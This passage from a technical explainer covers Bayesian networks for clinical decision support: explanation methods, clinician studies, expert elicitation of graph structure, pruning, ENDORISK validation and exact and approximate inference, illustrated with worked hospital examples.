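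Kyrimi and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, within ten minutes of an injured patient's arrival. One patient had an 11% chance of it. The explanation listed four reasons for concern: more than half a liter of fluids before reaching hospital, a very low level of consciousness, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. It listed high blood pressure, normal lactate and no long bone fracture as reassuring. The second level showed that these findings affected the prediction through two variables. The patient's tissues were probably getting enough oxygen (95%), but the chance of severe tissue injury had more than tripled, to 49%. The program described the overall risk as a "14% INCREASE" over the average patient, meaning a rise from just under 10% to 11%, though a hurried reader might take it for 14 percentage points.

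Removing findings one at a time is known to miss some that matter. Suppose either of two conditions is enough to cause an outcome, and the patient has both. Removing one leaves the outcome certain because of the other, so each has an impact of zero. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this risk because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of findings. In large networks, the explanation also leaves out variables outside the outcome's Markov blanket.

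In a test of the method, 16 clinicians each assessed the same 10 real cases. They first judged each case without the network, then saw its prediction, with an explanation in half of the cases.

In 71% of the initial assessments, the explanation included at least half of the findings that the clinician had considered important. That is encouraging, but the researchers didn't penalize extra findings, so an explanation that listed every finding would have scored 100%. Clinicians rated about 65% of the explanations as clear. They liked the first level of explanation but found the third too wordy, and one wondered whether a lactate of 4.5 would count against the condition and 4.6 in favor of it.

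The explanations didn't increase trust in the predictions (p = 0.82), and clinicians planned the same next steps as before. In patients who did have coagulopathy, clinicians who saw an explanation gave higher assessments of the condition than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). This is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons and only just passed the usual threshold. The researchers also chose only cases that the network got right, so the study couldn't show whether an explanation helps a doctor notice a bad prediction, which is arguably the main reason for wanting one.

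### What open tables can hide

The arrow between severe illness and the lab result can point either way without changing any prediction, because both graphs encode the same independences. Two graphs do this if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected variables pointing to a third. So A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent, but A → B ← C is not equivalent to them. No number of complete patient records can distinguish between equivalent graphs.

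The hospital network has no common effect whose causes are not joined by an arrow. Severity and the drug both point to death, but an arrow also joins them to each other. As a result, eight graphs with nine numbers each fit the hospital's records equally well, and each of the four arrows is reversed in at least one of them. In two of the eight, death comes first and points to severity and the drug. All eight graphs have the same independences, so an expert can read these off any of them. Reading the arrows as causes, which matters for predicting the effects of actions, requires knowledge from outside the records. In the marker example, however, no other graph has the same independences as infection → marker ← injury.

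Large tables are also hard to inspect. A doctor can judge all four rows in the hospital's table for death. With ten yes/no parents, the table would have 1,024 rows unless the builder imposed a simpler pattern, and each row would describe a very specific kind of patient, whom the doctor may never have met. To see a general pattern, such as whether the drug usually helps, the doctor would have to compare hundreds of pairs of rows.

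Even when a network's tables are small, it can be hard to see from them how the network turns inputs into decisions. Suppose a hospital knows each patient's lab result and treatment but not the severity. The network gives four possible predictions.

| Lab result | On the drug? | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 27.3% |
| high | no | 14.0% |
| normal | yes | 8.4% |
| normal | no | 5.3% |

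If the hospital flags patients with a risk above 15%, it flags those who have a high result and are on the drug. At a threshold of 10%, it flags everyone with a high result, whether or not they are on the drug. At 8%, it flags anyone who has a high result or is on the drug. All three rules follow from the same nine numbers, but none of them appears in any table.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche explain networks by working out this decision function, which amounts to exhaustively analyzing the cases the network classifies as positive. Kyrimi and colleagues object that the explanation depends on the chosen threshold, while a support tool may show the doctor a risk that varies smoothly. The hospital's thresholds show that this is a real problem. But for a ward that acts at a fixed threshold, the decision function is exactly what staff need to know. Finding it gets harder as the number of inputs grows,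 and there may be no short rule that summarizes it.

### Evidence from users

Researchers have studied the methods much more than whether people can use what these networks show. Butz (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, notes that physicians can find the networks hard to interpret, especially large ones, and that the calculations don't imitate human reasoning. One remedy in the thesis is to turn the most probable explanation into sentences. The program starts from the evidence and adds the most strongly implied value at each step. A doctor who disagrees with a step can change it, and the program rewrites the rest. In a small diabetes network, a recent meal best explains high blood sugar, and the patient probably isn't diabetic. If the doctor insists on diabetes, the program suggests that the insulin-producing cells are working poorly.

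The text grows quickly. For a breast cancer network with 16 variables, four of them observed, the program produced 12 sentences, and the conclusion that cancer was very unlikely appeared in the fifth. One sentence read "In the pre-established combination other shape is highly likely." Butz considers the result reasonable "although clearly not trivial".

Another method in the thesis builds arguments for or against a claim the user makes. It translates the network into rules and gives each rule a strength, which is the probability of its conclusion divided by that of the most likely alternative. In one example, patients with high blood sugar have a 0.931 probability of not being on insulin, so the rule has a strength of 0.931 / 0.069 = 13.5. An argument's strength is the product of its rules' strengths. This resembles the certainty factors in MYCIN, and Butz warns that the product doesn't follow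 the laws of probability. The exact prediction still comes from the network, but the argument for it is a simplification.

Butz also designed a study comparing four published explanation methods, including one by Kyrimi, with the bare network. Medical staff were hard to recruit during the pandemic, so participants played a detective investigating a stabbing. Some methods used their own terms, such as the "levels" in Kyrimi's, and Butz had to add instructions on how to read the explanations. The study measured whether people felt they understood but not whether they did, and a fluent explanation can leave people confident and mistaken.

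The Bayesian network's explanations did badly in a direct comparison with two others. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed 10 clinicians in Pavia predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each clinician saw 10 cases and, for each, rated a Bayesian network's explanation and two post hoc explanations of a tree ensemble. The post hoc methods were SHAP, which scores how far each input pushed the prediction up or down, and AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree around the patient.

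Although its tables are open to inspection, the Bayesian network got the lowest ratings for both understandability and help with the decision. SHAP, which explained an opaque model with a simple bar chart, was the favorite, chosen in 72% of ratings by infectious disease specialists and 44% by emergency doctors. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and 20 to 30 seconds on each of the network's, and they often skipped the network's altogether. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the network's explanations may have been unclear or the training, a recorded video, inadequate. With only 10 clinicians and one network, the study can't show that Bayesian networks are harder to understand in general.

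More worryingly, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong and had told the clinicians that some were. The clinicians gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations, so the study can't show which explanation, if any, encouraged them to agree. The wrong cases may also have been harder to judge. Even so, the explanations clearly didn't make the clinicians good at catching errors.

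Clinicians may not be looking for transparency. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about decision support systems in general. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their usual work, and what they found relevant depended on their role. This suggests that clinicians using a Bayesian network may prefer an explanation of the decision, such as whether another test could change it, to a walkthrough of the probability tables.

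*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a clinical scenario study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms. These stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the outcome would have differed if the case had been different in some way. D-separation and the tables alone can't supply counterfactual explanations, because all eight equivalent hospital graphs give the same predictions but can disagree about what would have happened without the drug.

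## How expert knowledge sets and prunes the structure

No number of patient records can show which of the eight equivalent hospital graphs has its arrows pointing the right way, but a doctor can tell immediately because illness comes before death. Experts use this kind of knowledge to draw the graph, and then to prune it to a size that the records can support.

### Drawing the graph

Elicitation is the process of getting a graph, or its probabilities, from people who know the subject. The builder first asks what the network is for and what its users will know when they consult it, then defines each variable precisely enough for two people to record the same value. "Severe illness", for example, requires a written criterion, such as needing a ventilator. In *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, a 2025 questionnaire for documenting networks, the model's purpose is perhaps the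 most important item, and another item covers who had input into the design.

The builder then draws the arrows. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, so builders usually take one variable at a time and ask what directly influences it. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, note that a graph's conditional independences often come from experts' statements about what is irrelevant. At the hospital, the builder might ask, "If you already knew how ill the patient was, would the drug tell you anything more about the lab result?" If the answer is no, the builder leaves out the arrow between the drug and the lab result. Doctors sometimes draw an arrow from the lab result to severe illness, because they reason in that direction when they diagnose. Asking which of the two would change if someone altered the other usually corrects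 this.

Experts disagree, and an open discussion can end with everyone deferring to the most senior person. Drury and colleagues describe three formal methods for handling this. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a discussion before anyone gives an estimate. In the IDEA protocol, the experts make private estimates, discuss the evidence as a group, and privately revise their estimates. The organizers then average the revised estimates. Suppose four doctors put the risk of death for severely ill patients without the drug at 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.75, an average of 0.50. The discussion reveals that the last doctor was thinking only of patients in intensive care. She revises her figure to 0.55, and the average falls to 0.45.

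These methods are designed for numbers, but the same steps work for arrows. Each expert privately marks the arrows they think belong in the network, the group discusses the ones in dispute, and everyone marks them again. *A Bayesian Network Decision Support Tool for Low Back Pain* (Hill, Joyner and colleagues, 2021) proposed eliciting clinicians' reasoning with the RAND appropriateness procedure, in which a panel also gives ratings before and after a discussion.

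The last step is a review by people who didn't help build the network. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, a 2023 study, reports that several clinicians reached a consensus on a network for dangerous causes of back pain, and that independent reviewers largely agreed with its structure and content. The network's predictions were still weak for fractures and nerve root conditions, so expert agreement is useful but doesn't replace testing on patients.

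According to UK government guidance on analysis, quoted by Drury and colleagues, "formal expert elicitation is costly in time and resource", but many builders have no alternative. In one review that Drury and colleagues cite, 18 of 69 networks for environmental risk took their probabilities from experts alone, and another 41 combined expert judgement with data.

### Working from messy questionnaires

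Sometimes the only data are questionnaires and interviews with repetitive and contradictory answers. Two networks in forensic psychiatry use such data to assess the risk of violence among released prisoners and patients leaving secure hospitals. Their developers first identified the information a clinician would need to judge the risk, then worked out how the available answers related to it. Learning a graph directly from the answers would have limited the networks to what the questionnaires asked. The networks reached AUCs between 0.71 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 for existing methods.

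A graph can handle contradictory answers by treating each one as an imperfect report of something unobserved, much as CHILD treats a telephone report. Suppose 20% of patients misuse drugs. On the questionnaire, 70% of them admit it, and 2% of the other patients tick the box by mistake. An interviewer suspects misuse in 80% of the patients who misuse drugs and 10% of those who don't. If a patient denies misuse on the questionnaire but the interviewer suspects it, the probability of misuse is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.0784), or 38%. This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. A patient who lies on paper probably lies in person too, and an expert who knows this would add an arrow between the two reports.

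### Rules and priors for a learning algorithm

Experts can also guide an algorithm that learns the arrows from records. The algorithm needs this guidance because four variables allow 543 graphs, and ten allow more than four billion billion.

The simplest way for experts to guide the structure is to forbid arrows. If no arrow may leave death, three of the eight equivalent hospital graphs remain. A time order forbids many arrows at once. Suppose the doctors put severity first, the drug and the lab result next, and death last, and rule out any arrow that runs backwards in time. That leaves 96 of the 543 graphs and only one of the eight equivalent ones, the graph the hospital started with. The order has to follow when events happened rather than when they were recorded, since a hospital may record a diagnosis days after the illness began. Experts can also require arrows. Requiring severity to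 point to both the lab result and death reduces the 96 graphs to 24.

Fixed rules of this kind have a weakness. If a rule is wrong, no amount of contrary data can overturn it. Xu and Corter (2026), in *KG-SoftMAP*, call hard constraints brittle for this reason and use a prior over graphs instead. The algorithm looks for the graph with the highest total of two scores:

log P(records | graph) + log P(graph)

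The first term measures how well the graph fits the records, with an automatic penalty for extra table entries. The second measures how plausible the graph was beforehand. Xu and Corter build it up arrow by arrow. Each possible arrow has a confidence w between 0 and 1, and including the arrow adds roughly −4.6 + 6.0 × w to the score. An arrow that nobody has suggested has a w of 0 and lowers the score by 4.6 points, which corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 against it. A suggested arrow with full confidence raises it by 1.4 points, or odds of 4 to 1 in favor. The prior favors an arrow only when w is above about 0.77. Below that, a suggestion only reduces the penalty.

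The pharmacologist's disputed arrow from the drug to the lab result is an example. In the hospital's records of 1,000 patients, 75% of the severely ill who received the drug had a high result, compared with 90% of those who didn't. If the drug makes no difference among the less ill, adding the arrow makes the records about 11 times as probable, a gain of 2.4 in log probability. The arrow also adds two numbers to the lab result's probability table, and a standard approximation subtracts half the logarithm of the number of patients for each. The table below assumes that larger hospitals would see the same percentages.

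| Patients | Gain in fit | Charge for two numbers | Total with no prior | Total if the pharmacologist is certain | Total if nobody suggested the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 6.9 | −4.5 | −3.1 | −9.1 |
| 3,000 | 7.2 | 8.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −5.4 |
| 10,000 | 24.0 | 9.2 | +14.8 | +16.2 | +10.2 |

The algorithm adds the arrow when the total is positive. With 1,000 patients it leaves the arrow out even if the pharmacologist is certain, and with 10,000 it adds the arrow even if nobody thought of it. The expert's opinion affects the result only at sample sizes between these two. An expert who is sure of an arrow and has few records should therefore require it, though the records then can't correct a mistake.

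### Removing arrows and variables

A graph learned from a single set of records doesn't show which of its arrows are reliable. To estimate this, the builder can use the bootstrap: draw 1,000 patients at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, learn a graph from this sample, and repeat the process several hundred times. An arrow's strength is the share of these graphs that contain it, and the builder drops arrows whose strength is below a chosen cutoff.

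Strength in this sense measures how reliably the data reveal an arrow, not how much the arrow matters. By a rough calculation, the arrow from the drug to the lab result would appear in fewer than one in ten graphs learned from bootstrap samples of the hospital's 1,000 records, so a cutoff of 0.7 would remove it. With 10,000 records and the same percentages, it would appear in nearly all the graphs, and the cutoff would keep it. The arrow has the same small effect on the predicted risk of death in both cases. The largest change is for a patient with a high result who isn't on the drug, whose predicted risk is 13.0% if the builder fits the tables without the arrow and 14.0% with it.

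Experts can prune by judgment instead. Clinicians removed biologically implausible arrows from the COVID-19 network, and a physician adjusted the learned graph behind the Gamma Knife network. Drury and colleagues note that experts can usually judge fairly easily how strongly each parent influences a variable, which identifies the weakest arrows. A builder can also limit the number of parents. Xu and Corter allow at most four, so a yes/no variable with yes/no parents never needs more than 16 rows, but a variable with five real causes loses one of them.

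Pruning can also remove whole variables. In *Choosing the right treatment*, a network with 4 variables predicted as well as a naive Bayes model with 16. Some redundancy is expected when many variables lie outside the outcome's Markov blanket. Using fewer variables helps in a clinic, where staff have to collect every input, but it also leaves fewer to predict from when one is missing.

### Keeping the arrows but shrinking the tables

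Removing an arrow discards everything the parent contributes. Another approach is to keep the parent and use a simpler table, and Drury and colleagues review several ways to reduce the number of entries.

| Treatment of ten yes/no parents | Numbers to fill in |
|---|---|
| Full table | 1,024 |
| Remove one parent | 512 |
| Merge five parents into one yes/no summary by a fixed rule | 64 |
| Let five pairs of parents act as separate causes | 20 |
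| Let each parent act as a separate cause (noisy-OR) | 10 |

Drury and colleagues call the merging approach "divorcing". In the Asia network, for example, the variable "tuberculosis or lung cancer" stands between those two diseases and their shared consequences. Divorcing works best when the merged parents belong together, because the table can no longer represent an interaction between a merged parent and one outside the group.

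The noisy-OR model assumes that each cause can produce the effect on its own and that the causes fail independently. If qᵢ is the probability that cause i fails to produce the effect, then

P(no effect) = the product of qᵢ over all the causes that are present

The earlier blood marker example suits this model well. The marker is high in 5% of patients with neither an infection nor an injury, so the builder adds a background cause that fails to raise it 95% of the time. Either condition alone raises the figure to 80%, so each fails to raise the marker with probability 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. With both conditions, the model gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 96%, compared with 95% in the full table.

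A plain noisy-OR model can't represent the drug in the hospital's table for death, because adding a cause can only make the effect more likely and the drug makes death less likely. The builder might instead treat the absence of the drug as a cause. The background risk is then 3%, severe illness alone raises it to 30%, and going without the drug alone raises it to 5%. For a severely ill patient without the drug, the model predicts 31%, when the true figure is 50%. The drug saves far more lives among the severely ill than among the rest, and the noisy-OR model has no parameter for that interaction, so it would have led the hospital to underestimate the drug's benefit in the patients who need it most.

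### ENDORISK from expert graph to clinic

ENDORISK, a network for endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb), combines most of these techniques. Before surgery, doctors have to decide whether to remove lymph nodes to check if the cancer has spread there (lymph node metastasis). Patients with metastasis benefit from further treatment, but routinely removing lymph nodes in early-stage cancer hasn't improved outcomes and causes complications in 15% to 20% of patients.

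Reijnen, Gogou and colleagues (2020), in *Preoperative risk stratification in endometrial cancer (ENDORISK) by a Bayesian network model*, built the network from the records of 763 patients at ten European hospitals. They listed 21 candidate variables and drew a first graph by hand, using a literature review and meetings with experts. The graph began with three variables that describe how a tumour progresses: its grade (how abnormal the cells look), how deeply it has grown into the muscle of the womb, and whether it has entered nearby lymph or blood vessels. Pathologists can determine these only after surgery, so the network never uses them as inputs, but as unobserved links between the preoperative tests and the outcome.

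The team checked how well the graph fitted the records after each change. This check is useful for comparing graphs of similar size, but a builder can't use it to decide when to stop adding arrows, because an extra arrow never worsens the fit to the same records. The team pruned the graph in the second stage, when it ran two search algorithms, learned 500 bootstrap graphs and considered only arrows with a strength above 0.7. Age, body mass index, hemoglobin and white blood cell count all fell below the cutoff, and the team left them out. But only 53 patients had a confirmed metastasis, and the node status of another 270 was unknown. With so few cases, a modest but real influence could easily miss the cutoff.

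The final network has nine predictors: the grade found in the biopsy, four proteins in the tumour, a blood marker called Ca-125, the platelet count, enlarged lymph nodes on a scan, and abnormal cells in a cervical smear. With no information about the patient, the predicted risk of metastasis is 8.6%. For a patient with a grade 2 tumour and bad results for Ca-125, the smear and one of the proteins, it rises to 77.7%. The graph shows why, since the probability that the tumour has invaded lymph or blood vessels rises from 16.4% to 71.6%.

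Reijnen and colleagues tested ENDORISK on one group of Norwegian patients and one of Dutch patients. Grube, Reijnen and colleagues later tested it on records from a hospital in Tübingen, Germany (*Improved preoperative risk stratification in endometrial carcinoma patients*, 2022). Vinklerová, Ovesná and colleagues did the same with records from a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic (*External validation study of endometrial cancer preoperative risk stratification model (ENDORISK)*, 2022), leaving out patients whose data had been used for the original network.

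| Test group | Patients tested for metastasis | With metastasis | AUC for metastasis | AUC for five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 446 | 52 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Netherlands | not tested | | | 0.84 |
| Tübingen | 247 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Brno | 226 | 41 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The AUC for metastasis was steady across hospitals. The AUC for survival fell to 0.70 in Tübingen, but that estimate rests on only 32 cancer deaths. In Brno, ENDORISK ranked patients well but underestimated the risk of the sickest. It predicted about 31 metastases where doctors found 41, though chance could explain the gap, and in some advanced stages it predicted much better survival than patients had. Vinklerová and colleagues conclude that the network needs further training on high-risk and advanced cases.

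Whether the network is safe enough to spare patients surgery depends on how many metastases it misses. Reijnen and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.6%, because 4 of the 249 Norwegian patients with a predicted risk below 5% had a metastasis. The rate is usually calculated among patients who have the condition, which gives 4 of 52, or 7.7%. A patient with a low predicted risk wants to know the first figure, but a hospital deciding on a policy needs both. In the Norwegian and Tübingen groups combined, a 5% cutoff misses 5 of 72 metastases.

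Lombaers, Vrede and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis*, asked 41 Dutch clinicians in eight focus groups what would help or hinder the use of ENDORISK. Most were gynecologists, and most thought it would help them counsel patients. They worried about explaining the model and its percentages, and about hospitals testing for the proteins in different ways. Some also wanted variables that the network lacked, such as the tumour's molecular type and how deep it appeared on a scan, but they feared that too many variables would make the model slow and expensive to use. Builders face the same trade-off when adding arrows, but clinicians care more about the cost of obtaining a value than about the number of rows in a table.

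The clinicians considered a 10% cutoff relevant for deciding whether to examine the lymph nodes. Lombaers and colleagues support this by writing that it would miss only 4.3% of patients with metastasis. That can't be right as worded, because the 5% cutoff already missed 7.7% of them in Norway and a higher cutoff can't miss fewer. The 4.3% is probably the share of patients below the cutoff who turn out to have a metastasis. In Tübingen that share was 3.7%, but the 7 patients it represents were more than a third of the 20 with metastasis.

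None of these studies shows how much the experts' arrows contributed. Reijnen and colleagues compared ENDORISK with predictions from tumour grade alone, which had a much lower AUC, but not with a graph learned entirely from data.

### What expert arrows do to accuracy

*Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks* (Nzomo and Moodley, 2025) does make this comparison, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Nzomo and Moodley took 16 risk factors from the medical literature and stored them in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Each link between a risk factor and the disease also pointed to its supporting publications. They then built three networks for 2,242 patients of a Boston hospital and tested each on a held-out fifth of the patients.

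| Network | Source of the arrows | Main source of the numbers | AUC | Affected patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | literature | literature | 0.74 | 41% |
| Hybrid | literature | hospital records | 0.80 | 87% |
| Data-driven | hospital records | hospital records | 0.84 | 83% |

The first two networks have identical arrows, so the rise in AUC from 0.74 to 0.80 comes from replacing published figures with local ones. This supports the common practice of taking the arrows from experts and the numbers from data. Letting an algorithm choose the arrows as well raised the AUC by another 0.04, but with about 450 test patients, part of that gain could be due to chance.

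Nzomo and Moodley prefer the hybrid network. The learned graph had unexpected connections and arrows that pointed the wrong way medically, and they consider it overfitted to the hospital's data. The evidence for overfitting is weak, since the learned network did better on patients it had never seen. It might do worse at another hospital, but they didn't test that. Some of the wrong-way arrows may also be harmless for prediction, like the reversible ones in the hospital network.

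The expert structure made the probability table for atrial fibrillation much smaller. If all 16 risk factors pointed directly at it, the table would have about 8.6 million rows. Nzomo and Moodley instead grouped the factors into five categories, such as lifestyle and other illnesses, and summarized each as low, medium or high risk, which leaves 243 combinations. The summaries rely on hand-made rules, which also need checking. In the knowledge-driven network, smoking has four times the weight of alcohol misuse, but the stated reason is that heavy drinking has the stronger effect. Either the weights or the explanation must be the wrong way round, which a reader can notice only because the weights are written down.

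The hybrid network's predicted risks are too high for the full patient population because Nzomo and Moodley trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without atrial fibrillation, although only 9% of patients in the full database had the diagnosis. The network gives a 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a history of alcohol misuse a 64% risk. With a starting risk of 9%, the same evidence would give about 15%. The balanced sample doesn't affect the AUC, but a doctor who took the 64% literally would greatly overestimate her risk.

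### Language models as a source of arrows

Reading the literature and entering its findings by hand is slow, but a large language model can propose arrows in minutes. Xu and Corter tested whether such proposals help when data are scarce. They generated 1,000 cases from each of six well-known networks, including CHILD and Asia, and deleted most of the values. If only 5% of values remain, two given variables appear together in about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 cases, far too few to detect an arrow.

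They scored each learned graph with directed F1, which is 1 if the graph has exactly the right arrows in the right directions and 0 if it has none of them. When 5% of values remained, methods that used only the data scored near zero, while the new method, with a prior based on the true arrows plus some false ones, scored 0.19 to 0.32. When 20% to 40% of values remained, the new method scored 0.44 to 0.97, and the best score from data alone was 0.48. This test favors the new method, since experts rarely start with a list that contains all the right arrows.

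In a more realistic test, a language model received paraphrased descriptions of the variables, without the network's name, and proposed the arrows. It reproduced the small Asia network perfectly. For CHILD, it proposed 37 arrows, which included 20 of the 25 true ones, but about 17 were wrong or backwards. The learner that used these suggestions as a prior scored 0.66 when 40% of values remained, compared with 0.00 from the data alone.

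The language model's list alone would have scored about 0.65. On Sachs, a network of proteins, the list alone would have scored 0.68, and the combination scored 0.72. At this level of sparsity, nearly all of the correct arrows therefore came from the language model, and the data corrected few of its mistakes. When Xu and Corter tried a prior that gave high confidence only to false arrows, the score fell to 0.00. Anyone who relies on a language model for arrows should treat them like a single well-read expert's and have others review them before use.

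### When a plausible cut is a mistake

Removing an arrow because it seems implausible can discard a real dependency. Suppose the severity of a patient's illness affects both the lab result and the risk of death, but the hospital never records it. An algorithm that learns a network of the drug, the lab result and death finds an arrow from the lab result to death. A clinician removes the arrow, reasoning correctly that a lab result can't cause death.

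The remaining arrows connect the lab result to the drug and the drug to death. The network now predicts a 13.8% risk of death after a high result and 9.0% after a normal one, but the true figures are 20.3% and 5.7%. The clinician was right that the lab result does not itself cause death. However, the deleted arrow had captured the association created by severe illness, which raises both the lab value and the risk of death, so removing it made the predictions worse.

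If the network only has to predict, the arrow should stay, with a note that it doesn't represent a cause. If doctors will use the network to choose treatments, an arrow that stands in for an unrecorded cause can mislead them. In that case it is better to add severity as an unobserved variable, as ENDORISK does with vessel invasion, and let experts estimate the probabilities that the records can't provide. Deleting the arrow wouldn't solve the problem.

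The opposite mistake is to keep a plausible arrow between variables that have no direct link. This usually does less harm when records are plentiful, because the estimated probabilities come out nearly the same for every value of the extra parent. With few records, the estimates in the extra rows are mostly noise. Builders can test adding or removing an arrow by fitting the network both ways and comparing the predictions, including their calibration, on patients whose records weren't used to fit either version. If a veto makes the predictions clearly worse, the expert and the builder should look for a missing variable before accepting the veto.

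## What-if queries that condition on evidence

In a conditional what-if query, the user enters hypothetical values for any of the variables, and the program calculates the new probabilities of any others. The calculation is the same as for a real patient's evidence. For example, a doctor deciding whether to order the lab test can enter a high result and see the risk of death rise to 20.3%, then enter a normal result and see it fall to 5.7%.

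The answer to such a query describes patients who turn out to have the value, not what would happen if someone changed it. For example, patients on the drug are more likely to die than the others, even though the drug lowers the risk.

### Asking in every direction

Derks and de Waal call a query predictive if it follows the arrows, from causes to effects, and diagnostic if it goes against them. It is inter-causal if it goes from one cause of a shared effect to another cause, as in explaining away. Many useful queries mix these types. For example, the query from the lab result to death goes against the arrow to severity and then along the arrows to death.

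| What the user enters | What the user reads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | High lab result | 34% | 90% |
| High lab result | Death | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Death | Severe illness | 20% | 64% |
| Death, on the drug | Severe illness | 20% | 95% |

A hospital reviewing its deaths might ask the third question. Severely ill patients who die make up 0.068 of all patients, and all patients who die make up 0.1064, so 64% of the patients who die are severely ill (0.068 / 0.1064).

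A logistic regression that predicts death from the lab result would also give 20.3% and 5.7%. But it can't be used to predict the lab result from death, because it contains no estimate of how common high results are. The hospital would have to fit a separate regression for each choice of target and inputs. Four variables allow 32 such choices, and the 20 variables in CHILD allow more than 10 million. Separately fitted regressions can also contradict one another, whereas a network's answers all come from one joint distribution. If the hospital needs only one of the answers, a single regression may be enough.

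### Variable elimination by hand

Programs can answer these queries without listing every combination of values. The standard method, variable elimination, removes the variables that aren't in the query one at a time. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues explain in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) that it relies on a rule from school algebra, which lets you replace ab + ac with a(b + c) and do one multiplication instead of two.

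Suppose the hospital wants to know how many of the patients who died had a high lab result. The question doesn't mention severity or the drug, so the program eliminates both. It starts with the drug, which appears in two tables, its own and the one for death. For each level of severity, it multiplies the matching entries and adds them up:

- severely ill: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34
- less ill: 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.048

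These two numbers form a new table that no longer mentions the drug. The program then eliminates severity in the same way, once for each lab result:

- high: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.048 = 0.0689
- normal: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.048 = 0.0375

The answer is 0.0689 / (0.0689 + 0.0375), or 65%. The forward and backward answers differ only in the denominator, so dividing 0.0689 by 0.34, the share of all patients with a high result, gives the familiar 20.3%.

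This took 12 multiplications, whereas listing all eight combinations would have taken 24. The order of elimination also matters. Severity appears in all four tables, so eliminating it first would have produced a table with an entry for every combination of drug and lab result, which is twice as large.

### When exact answers become too expensive

Eliminating a variable creates a table covering every variable that shared a table with it, and some of these tables can be enormous. Peyrard and colleagues explain that the work grows linearly with the number of variables in the network but exponentially with its treewidth. Treewidth is the number of variables in the largest new table when the program uses the best possible order. Finding that order is a hard problem (NP-complete, according to *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*), so programs use rules of thumb, such as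 next eliminating the variable with the fewest neighbors. A poor order slows the calculation but doesn't change the answer.

Many real networks have small treewidths. *Decomposition for Bayesian Networks* (2026) gives estimates of 3 for CHILD, 8 for a network that diagnoses printer faults and 10 for Pigs, a genetics network with 441 variables. Dense connections make exact inference difficult. In QMR-DT, a large network for general medicine, diseases point to the findings they can cause. Once a doctor observes a finding, all its possible causes become dependent on one another through explaining away. A general-purpose program then needs one table that covers all of them, and *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) concludes that general exact methods are infeasible. Heckerman had found an exact method that uses the network's simplified tables, but its running time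 doubles with each positive finding.

The alternative is to approximate the answer. In the simplest method, the program simulates patients from the tables and keeps those who match the evidence. Of 10,000 simulated hospital patients, about 3,400 will have a high lab result, and the share of them who die will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of 20.3%. Halving that error takes four times as many patients. If the evidence occurs in one patient in 10,000, the program will keep only about one of the simulated patients, which is too few to estimate the share who die.

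Other methods replace the network with a simpler one and solve that exactly. Peyrard and colleagues report that these methods can be accurate and much faster than simulation, but the errors don't necessarily shrink with more computing time. Heckerman notes that even approximate inference is NP-hard, so some networks are too hard for every known method.

### Larger networks and many queries at once

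Briglia, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, speed up the calculation by answering many queries together. They keep the graph but replace each table with a component that processes parent values in batches on a graphics processor. The component can still be a table, or it can be a linear formula or a neural network.

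They tested artificial networks with 10 to 10,000 variables and 13 published ones with up to 1,041. On artificial networks of discrete variables, their exact method was as accurate as pgmpy, an established library that runs on an ordinary processor. On networks with 1,000 or more variables, pgmpy took tens of seconds per query, while their exact method took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Their exact method ran out of memory on two of the five networks with 10,000 variables, but an approximate method completed all five.

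The largest gains came from running queries in batches. On networks with 50 variables, one approximate method took 0.09 milliseconds per query when it ran 1,024 queries together, 456 times faster than a query run alone. This would help a program that compares thousands of hypothetical cases but would make little difference to a doctor asking about one patient. For a single query on continuous variables, pgmpy was faster, at 2.6 milliseconds compared with 12.

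The largest networks in the tests, with 10,000 variables, used tables and linear formulas instead of neural networks, because neural components exceeded the 20-minute training limit somewhere between 100 and 500 variables. On smaller networks with irregular continuous data, neural components reduced the error to between a third and 60% of the linear formulas' error. Briglia and colleagues drew all their evidence from cases generated by the true network, so the tests show little about how well the networks handle the strange combinations that a user might enter in a what-if query.

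### Choosing the next test

What-if queries can show which test to do next. For each test, the program enters each possible result, records how far the prediction moves, and averages these changes, weighted by how likely each result is.

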